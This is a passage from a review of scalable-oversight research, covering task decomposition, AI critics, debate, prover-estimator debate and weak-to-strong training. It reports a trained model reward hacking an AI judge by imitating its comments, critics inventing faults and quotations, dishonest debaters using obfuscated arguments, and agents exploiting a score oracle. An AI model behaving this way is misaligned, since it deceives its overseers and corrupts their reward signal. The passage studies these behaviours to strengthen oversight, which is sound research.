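How completely an evaluator can split a question depends on what they know about the subject. Someone who knows the calendar rule can check the leap-year program with one test for each of four kinds of year: those not divisible by 4, those divisible by 4 but not by 100, those divisible by 100 but not by 400, and those divisible by 400. These tests would expose Program A, which gets 1900 wrong. An evaluator who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would test only two kinds, and Program A would pass both tests.

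The medical parts of the statin question are easier than the whole because clinical trials have studied many of them. Suppose the patient has a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years and the drug would reduce it by a quarter, to 7.5%. Forty such patients would have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one heart attack. The patient's values determine whether that benefit is worth a daily tablet and a chance of muscle pain, so asking more medical questions won't settle it.

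A research proposal is hard to split into parts that are easier to judge. An evaluator can check the budget, the timetable and the earlier literature separately, but judging whether the idea will work is about as hard as answering the original question. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty in AI safety research. For example, researchers may experiment on one model to learn whether a different model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Someone then has to judge how relevant the experiment is, and experts may disagree. Existing decomposition methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

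### Small errors add up

Even when a question splits well, many fairly reliable verdicts can produce an unreliable result. If a judge is right about each step with probability $q$, and errors are independent, the chance of being right about all $n$ steps is $q^n$. With 20 steps, each judged correctly 98% of the time,

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If a person checks a 20-step solution and each verdict has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one verdict is wrong is about one in three. With 100 steps, the chance that every verdict is right falls to 13%. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) considers a similar constant error rate for mistakes in the solution itself. At 2% per step, the first mistake comes at step 50 on average.

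The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdicts combine. A proof is rejected if any step is rejected, so a judge that is 98% accurate on each step would wrongly reject about a third of valid 20-step proofs. It would still catch a single bad step at least 98% of the time, however long the proof is. In amplification or book summaries, each level builds on the answers below it, so one wrong answer near the bottom can make the final result wrong. In the computing puzzles, for example, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model had been on questions one level easier, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right at once.

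A judge with high average accuracy can also miss many of the bad steps. If one step in 20 is bad, a judge who accepts everything is right about 95% of steps. A judge with 98% accuracy could recognise every good step and still miss 40% of the bad ones. Optimisation pressure would make this pattern more likely.

Repeated checking helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three independent judges vote on each of the 20 steps, and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that every majority verdict is right rises from 67% to about 98%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 67%.

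### Letting a model choose the parts

In two tests from 2026, a model split the questions into parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to split each question into an average of about nine parts, answer each part, and rate its confidence in each answer. People without specialist training answered the parts where its confidence was below 80% and could overrule its answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers.

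The researchers tried this on the 191 questions the model was least confident about. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require a web search, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The samples were very small. Only about 15 questions came from GPQA Diamond, so five or six answers could account for the whole drop. The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human checking, because GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people.

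Accuracy didn't change on three tests of whether people could recognise deception. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. When an AI system gave gardening advice, for example, the parts were about gardening. None was about whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers to all of them could not have answered the original question.

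Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to correct this by having the model explain how each part related to the overall question. They used a version of Google's Gemini and tested the method on 3,957 items, from factual questions to plans that an AI agent might carry out. The model answered the parts it was confident about. People could edit those answers, and they also answered the remaining parts and reviewed the final answer. At least three people judged each item, and the most common verdict was used as the result.

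| | People alone | People with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

By these figures, Gemini working alone was wrong on about 1,440 items. People got about 520 of these right without the split, but only about 315 with it. The overall gain came from items Gemini had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Human overseers are meant to catch unsafe plans, but in one dataset people's accuracy on those plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with the split.

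One reason may be that the model left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no part for the person to answer. People mostly reviewed completed work, as in Recchia's experiments, where reviewers tended to defer to the model. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the conditions was observational, so the split may not have caused all of the difference.

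Amplification requires a person working with copies of a model to do better than the model alone. Gemini alone was about 63.5% accurate, and people with the split did about one point better, which could be due to chance. They also made more of the same mistakes as Gemini than unaided people did, and a model trained on their verdicts would probably learn those mistakes. However, in both experiments a model chose how to split the question. In Christiano's proposal, the person chooses the questions, at least at first, and neither experiment tested that.

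### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues' most serious objection applies even when every part is sound and people judge it correctly. They consider a safety assessment that combines many research papers into one estimate of the risk that a new AI model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers share an assumption, treating them as independent can make the estimate far too low.

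Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the risk is 10% before anyone reads the papers, which means odds of 1 to 9. There are ten papers, and each reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds of danger become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{531{,}441},$$

or about two in a million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that after reading them there is still a 20% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the papers show nothing and the risk is still 10%. The overall risk is then

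$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0.0002\% \approx 2\%,$$

which is more than 10,000 times higher.

A reviewer could check every paper line by line without noticing the problem, because each may be correct if the theory is true. Ninety more papers that rely on the same theory would leave the risk at about 2%. One study that lowered the chance that the theory is false from 20% to 5% would cut the risk to about 0.5%.

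Some dependencies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are harder to see. The AI agents that wrote the papers may share training data, and the reviewers may all share some of the same beliefs. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If ten papers depend on models lacking an ability and a new model has it, all ten fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, where specialists draw diagrams of which uncertainties depend on which. Such a diagram can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. Developers could instead base the assessment on a few important papers, but if an AI agent selects them, people have to trust its selection. A third suggestion is to have an agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. People could check these studies more thoroughly than the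 original research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much they capture. But the test rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so an assumption that all the original papers shared would probably carry over into the new studies.

### How easy the parts have to be

Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition remains useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole, even if some judgements are still difficult. Christiano and colleagues think a system that combines copies of a model can be slow and wasteful, as long as it does better than one copy. Training can build on even a 10% improvement and then repeat the process. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model might not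 have.

Splitting a question into easier parts can still make evaluators less accurate, because errors add up. Suppose they judge a whole answer correctly 60% of the time, and that after splitting it into 20 parts, they reach the right verdict only if they judge every part correctly. At 98% accuracy per part, splitting raises their overall accuracy to 67%. At 97%, splitting lowers it to 54%, even though each part is still far easier to judge than the whole. They break even at about 97.5%, or at a lower accuracy if they notice some of the errors when they combine the parts.

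Splitting a question can also show people where a claim came from or where they disagree, even if it doesn't make the final verdict more accurate. Wu and colleagues note that someone who finds an odd claim in a book summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage. Two experts who disagree about a research proposal could similarly identify the part they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

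A fair test would give evaluators of similar ability the same answers and the same total time. One group would judge each answer whole, a second would choose its own parts to check, and a third would check parts chosen by a model. Sandwiching tasks would suit this test because experts can supply the right verdicts. The researchers should report false acceptances separately from overall accuracy, because in Shi's experiment accuracy rose while people caught fewer of the model's errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests of this general kind on tasks where the evidence is correlated, and suggest measuring how well AI agents predict sets of related events. In the hardest version, researchers would then train a model on the combined verdicts and repeat the measurements, because the model might learn to make mistakes that none of the parts cover.

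## Critics and debate

A critic is a model or person that looks for faults in an answer for a judge. A judge who would never think to test the leap-year program on the year 1900 can run that test in seconds once a critic suggests it. Decomposition gives the judge smaller pieces to check, and a critic points to the piece most likely to be wrong.

### Faults found and faults invented

Saunders and colleagues had language models criticise summaries in 2022, and in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT criticised code that a model had written. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these critiques helped human evaluators find flaws, but that the critics also described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. If answers become harder to criticise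 faster than critics improve, evaluators will get less help with the answers they most need help judging.

When most answers are right, a critic that invents faults can lead a judge to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A critic names a real fault in 16 of them and invents a fault in 24 of the 80 right answers. A judge who believes every objection will reject 40 answers, 24 of which are right. A judge who can check each objection will reject only the 16 with real faults.

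A critique is most useful if the judge can test it. A judge can easily confirm that a program gives the wrong output for the input 1900, but it may take a specialist to assess whether a proposal underestimates how noisy the data will be, and a specialist might have noticed that problem without the critique.

### A contest between two models

A critic working alone has no opponent to point out claims it makes up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal relies on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the opponent needs to disprove only one.

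*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes only the step where the function calls a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

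Debate saves the judge a lot of checking if the debaters always argue about the right part. If each round halves the part in dispute, about 20 rounds will narrow an argument with a million steps down to one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can settle far harder problems this way than it could alone. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step if there is one.

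The judge also has to recognise a false step when it appears, and some bad answers may not contain one. For example, a research proposal can consist entirely of true statements and still be a poor use of money.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard version, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' mistakes in that study happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

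Consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer, is a rather weak baseline for judging debate. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it completely will be right 50% of the time, however good the model is. A model asked for its own opinion would usually do better. Some later experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend.

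### Why the early experiments disagreed

Many early experiments used the same kind of short-story questions as Bowman's timed reading task. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, and judges were more accurate with debate between skilled people than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with the story hidden. Debate helped human judges and weaker AI judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters.

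Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

Elasky and colleagues think some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. A judge who can't see the story learns something from every accurate quotation, and two debaters arguing opposite sides will together quote most of what matters. This advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story.

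In practice, judges sometimes lack evidence and sometimes have all of it but can't find the error. Someone judging advice about statins probably hasn't read the clinical trials, so a debater who quotes them supplies missing evidence. When the answer is a proof, the judge can read every line but needs help to see which one fails.

### People as judges

Two recent experiments measured people's opinions before and after they followed a debate or a consultancy.

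| Topic | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) reported the COVID-19 results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judgements were still right at the end.

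Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. The advantage among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o had reference sources for each claim, so these debates, like the ones about hidden stories, could supply evidence that the judges lacked.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no special documents. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged one case.

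The rise from 41% to 58% is statistically significant, but the group was small. The percentages fit 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group also started below 50% by chance, although the researchers had tried to recruit equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. If everyone had then guessed at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but a gap that large between such small groups could be chance. The two experiments together make a stronger case for debate, because both found a gain from debate and none from consultancy.

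Even after the debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of groups of judges, giving more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having people discuss the case with one another afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, unlike in the sandwiching experiments. Verdicts held with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

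A debater's style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that a more persuasive style shifted the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. One possible defence is to give the debaters' or consultant's words no weight by themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a form of consultancy in which the judge accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. This works only for answers that have such checks.

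### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks. Most of these judges had far more knowledge of the subjects than the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

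The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it tells the judge something new. The true statements were probably in the model judges' training data, so a debate gave them little new evidence but exposed them to a skilled argument for the wrong side. The human judges had more to learn from a debate. If this explanation is right, an expert might gain less from debate than a layperson, but the experiment didn't test experts.

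Panels of AI judges had trouble with conformity. The researchers told some judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others to start from a false one, then had them discuss the case. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority 26% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. Seven-member panels drawn at random from five different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies got slightly worse. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not fully explain their improvement.

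### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether debate will help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which saw the problem and the whole exchange, judged the answer. The comparison condition, called open consultancy, had no critic.

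The judges' scores are macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
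| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic had responded, and tended to summarise each side's arguments. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability.

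In every pairing, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, yet debate helped in only three, so that advantage alone doesn't explain when debate helps. A useful critic has to check answers better than the judge does, and comparing the critic's checking with its own problem-solving doesn't measure that.

When debate worked, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. For training, reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections.

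The rebuttals contributed almost nothing, since the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases when it saw only the opening statements. One independent critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate with fewer resources. The researchers tried replacing the critic with a second consultant in the programming tests, but this did not work, presumably because the second consultant only added more advocacy.

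Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. That test requires gold labels, which are easy to get for code but not for fuzzy tasks.

Debaters could also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work through their differences step by step towards a shared answer, which the judge then checks. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge, but was 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges. These figures come from one pair of models. A shared answer is easier to follow than a debate, but it doesn't help the judge notice when both models have made the same mistake.

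### Training a model against a critic

The experiments so far used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on a judge's verdicts with and without a critic. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the feedback that humans give in RLHF. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

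Researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key to measure the results, but not to set the rewards.

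Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to pad its solutions with text that imitated the judge's comments, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such text. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed close to its initial accuracy for much longer.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
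|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | |

The two-point gain in best accuracy is modest. The more useful result is that accuracy held up after the peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so the critic helps by making it less important to stop at the right time.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Even a 150-word limit leaves little room to explain a subtle error in a long proof.

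Even with the limit, the critic stopped acknowledging when solutions were good, although its instructions were to confirm correct ones. Its reward depended only on whether the judge rejected the solution. It found real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but their models weren't in training, so they hadn't learned to bluff. Rebuttals may become useful once training rewards critics for making faults up.

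Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, gave a less favourable result. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training also made the model in this experiment more accurate at mathematics, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments used different models and problems, and the model in the more favourable experiment could already solve most of its problems before training.

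Both studies used mathematics and AI judges. A mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of what the critic says, and the judge can try to solve the problem independently. Kenton and colleagues expect that it will be harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the false step in the dishonest debater's argument. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent this by using what they called an obfuscated argument.

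Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a number is prime. The number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway. This debater divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't say which, because finding out would mean factoring the number.

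Suppose a dishonest debater makes ten claims, one of which is false. An honest debater who challenges one at random has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim. The dishonest debater can then divide the challenged claim into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the debate is still following the real flaw is one in a million. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and sides with the dishonest debater.

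A judge could catch this particular trick by trusting the quick test. Barnes and Christiano found the same pattern in debates between people about physics, where no such test was available. For every physics question they studied, they could construct a wrong argument whose flaw was hard to find. Honest arguments about these questions were also long and depended on many steps. Whether the argument is honest or wrong, one debater says a mistake is unlikely, the other says there must be one, and nearly every step the judge checks is fine.

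This also limits what experts can prove to laypeople. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may know from experience that a certain approach usually goes wrong. That knowledge can be reliable even if it doesn't consist of steps that a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. The problem also affects iterated amplification, since a model may split a question into smaller ones that it can't answer.

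One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. In the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, and debate was supposed to avoid that work.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw:

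1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

At each level above the bottom, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. At the bottom, they compare it with the person's verdict. The prover gains if it was right about whether the estimate was too high or too low, and it gains more for larger errors. It loses if it was wrong.

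In the factoring example, the estimator can say that each interval has a 10% chance of containing the factor. It therefore gives each of the prover's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, but it is certain that one of them is false, so it rejects the overall conclusion. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average, the prover gains

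$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

To do better, the dishonest prover would have to know where the factor is, and then it would reveal the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover in this way with a comparable amount of computing, provided each argument splits into only a few claims at a time.

The honest prover faces two conditions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, which excludes the physicist's hunch. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

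$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong for that conclusion to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that $\rho = 4$ here, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion, even if the studies all share the same source of error. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true has $\rho = 100$, so a 1% doubt about each claim could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

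Many proofs depend on exact verdicts about many claims. If the prover can't find a more stable way to present a correct answer, the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that needs so many exact verdicts when the claims are vague. Even so, a developer might lose a good deal of correct work.

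The guarantee also weakens quickly as arguments get deeper. An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator's average errors must be smaller than this for the reward to be meaningful, and the computation the estimator needs grows with the square of the precision.

So far the protocol exists only as a theorem. Its first version defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the definition in July 2026. The theorem also assumes that the person judges the final small claim correctly, so it offers no protection against a judge with a systematic bias.

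### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most debate experiments record only whether the judge's verdict was right. If a critic invents a mistake in a wrong proof and the judge rejects the proof because of it, the experiment counts this as a success, even if the judge never notices the real mistake. Training with the same scoring rewards the critic for inventing mistakes.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well eight AI models could spot flawed solutions and how well they could say what was wrong with them. The solutions were to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and experts had noted the errors. Some models did about as well as others at spotting flawed solutions but clearly worse at identifying the errors. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was roughly level with Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions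 but worse at naming the error.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a bad reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and a human expert 26% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so some may not have one clear answer. The results suggest that a judge who already agrees with a critic's conclusion will seldom notice that the critic's reason is false, although none of the cases involved a live debate.

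Researchers could test this directly by planting one known error in each solution and counting a rejection as correct only if the judge names that error.

### Adding people to a strong AI judge

If people and AI models make different mistakes, using both as judges could work better than using either alone. Xu and colleagues tested the simplest version of this, in which a program chose between a person's answer and GPT-5-mini's based on how confident each was. On 952 test questions, the combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone and 49.9% for a majority vote of the people.

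People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a program that always chose the better answer would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual program scored far lower because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence didn't indicate when to ask a person.

Showing people the model's reasoning did little to change this. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which was about the model's own accuracy. The gain came mostly from questions the model had answered correctly, where people adopted its answer. They did not improve significantly on the questions it had got wrong. In Carro's experiment, people who discussed a debate with two AI models did not improve significantly either.

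Xu's study recruited people from an online platform, and specialists would presumably have corrected more of the model's mistakes. How much people can add also depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 19% and people 13%. On one test of spotting a deceptive assistant, people were right in 50 of 60 cases and the model in 49. Human judgement is more likely to help on tasks like that one, where people still match the model, than on questions of specialist fact.

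## Training on checkable tasks and relying on transfer

Rubrics, decomposition, critics and debate are all meant to help judge hard answers more accurately. Developers can also try to manage without better judgments by training the model on tasks that somebody can check and relying on transfer, in which the skill or honesty it learns carries over to tasks nobody can check. The training may use easier questions from the same field or a different task related to the real one. Developers can also train on the hard questions themselves, using labels from a teacher who often gets them wrong, and hope the model becomes better than its teacher.

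### From easy questions to hard ones

Evaluators who can mark school algebra but not research proofs could train a model on the algebra alone. This might help with the proofs, because the text used to pretrain a large model already includes a lot of advanced mathematics, and the model may only need to learn to use it. Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. However, they could measure this transfer only because the hard questions had answer keys.

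Easy questions may also fail to determine what the model learns. Suppose evaluators mark a model's answers about which years from 1901 to 2099 are leap years. The rule "every fourth year" and the full calendar rule give the same answer for all of these years, so no number of these questions can teach the model which rule to apply to 2100. Similarly, the true answer to an easy question is also the one evaluators approve, so human feedback gives equal rewards to a model that aims at truth and a model that aims at approval. The two aims lead to different answers only on hard questions, which nobody is marking. What the model does on those questions depends on what it knew before training and which aim is easier to learn.

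### From a weak teacher to a stronger pupil

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human evaluator:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making mistakes, and a much larger model, the pupil, trained on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

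Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the teacher and the well-trained large model that the pupil covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{pupil} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the pupil 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A pupil that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

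Pupils almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest pupils | Rewarding the pupil's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% across small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
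| Predicting which chat answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though a large gap remained |

The last row matters most here, because it is the job of a reward model in RLHF.

Rewarding confidence lets the pupil overrule its teacher. Let $f_w$ be the teacher's probability that the answer is "yes", $f$ the pupil's, and $\hat f$ the pupil's own view rounded to a firm 0 or 1. Training then minimises

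$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f),$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the pupil for departing from a target. If the teacher says 0.3, the pupil says 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. The pupil moves towards the teacher a little but keeps its "yes". With the smallest teacher and largest pupil, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also strengthens any mistake the pupil already favours, and it did not help when teacher and pupil were close in size.

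Plain training often went on too long. When pupils were much more capable than their teachers, they improved at first and then began to copy their teachers' errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping each pupil's training when it performed best would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human teachers might do worse than these small models. A large model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and has probably learned how people judge things, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. The large models in their experiments were also trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

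In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the problem to AI agents. They used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion, and tested them on judging chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

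The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score computed from those labels. They found a good method partly because they could use these scores to check whether they were improving. Some also used the scores to pick out runs that had done well by chance. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them label solutions without using the teacher or the pupil's knowledge.

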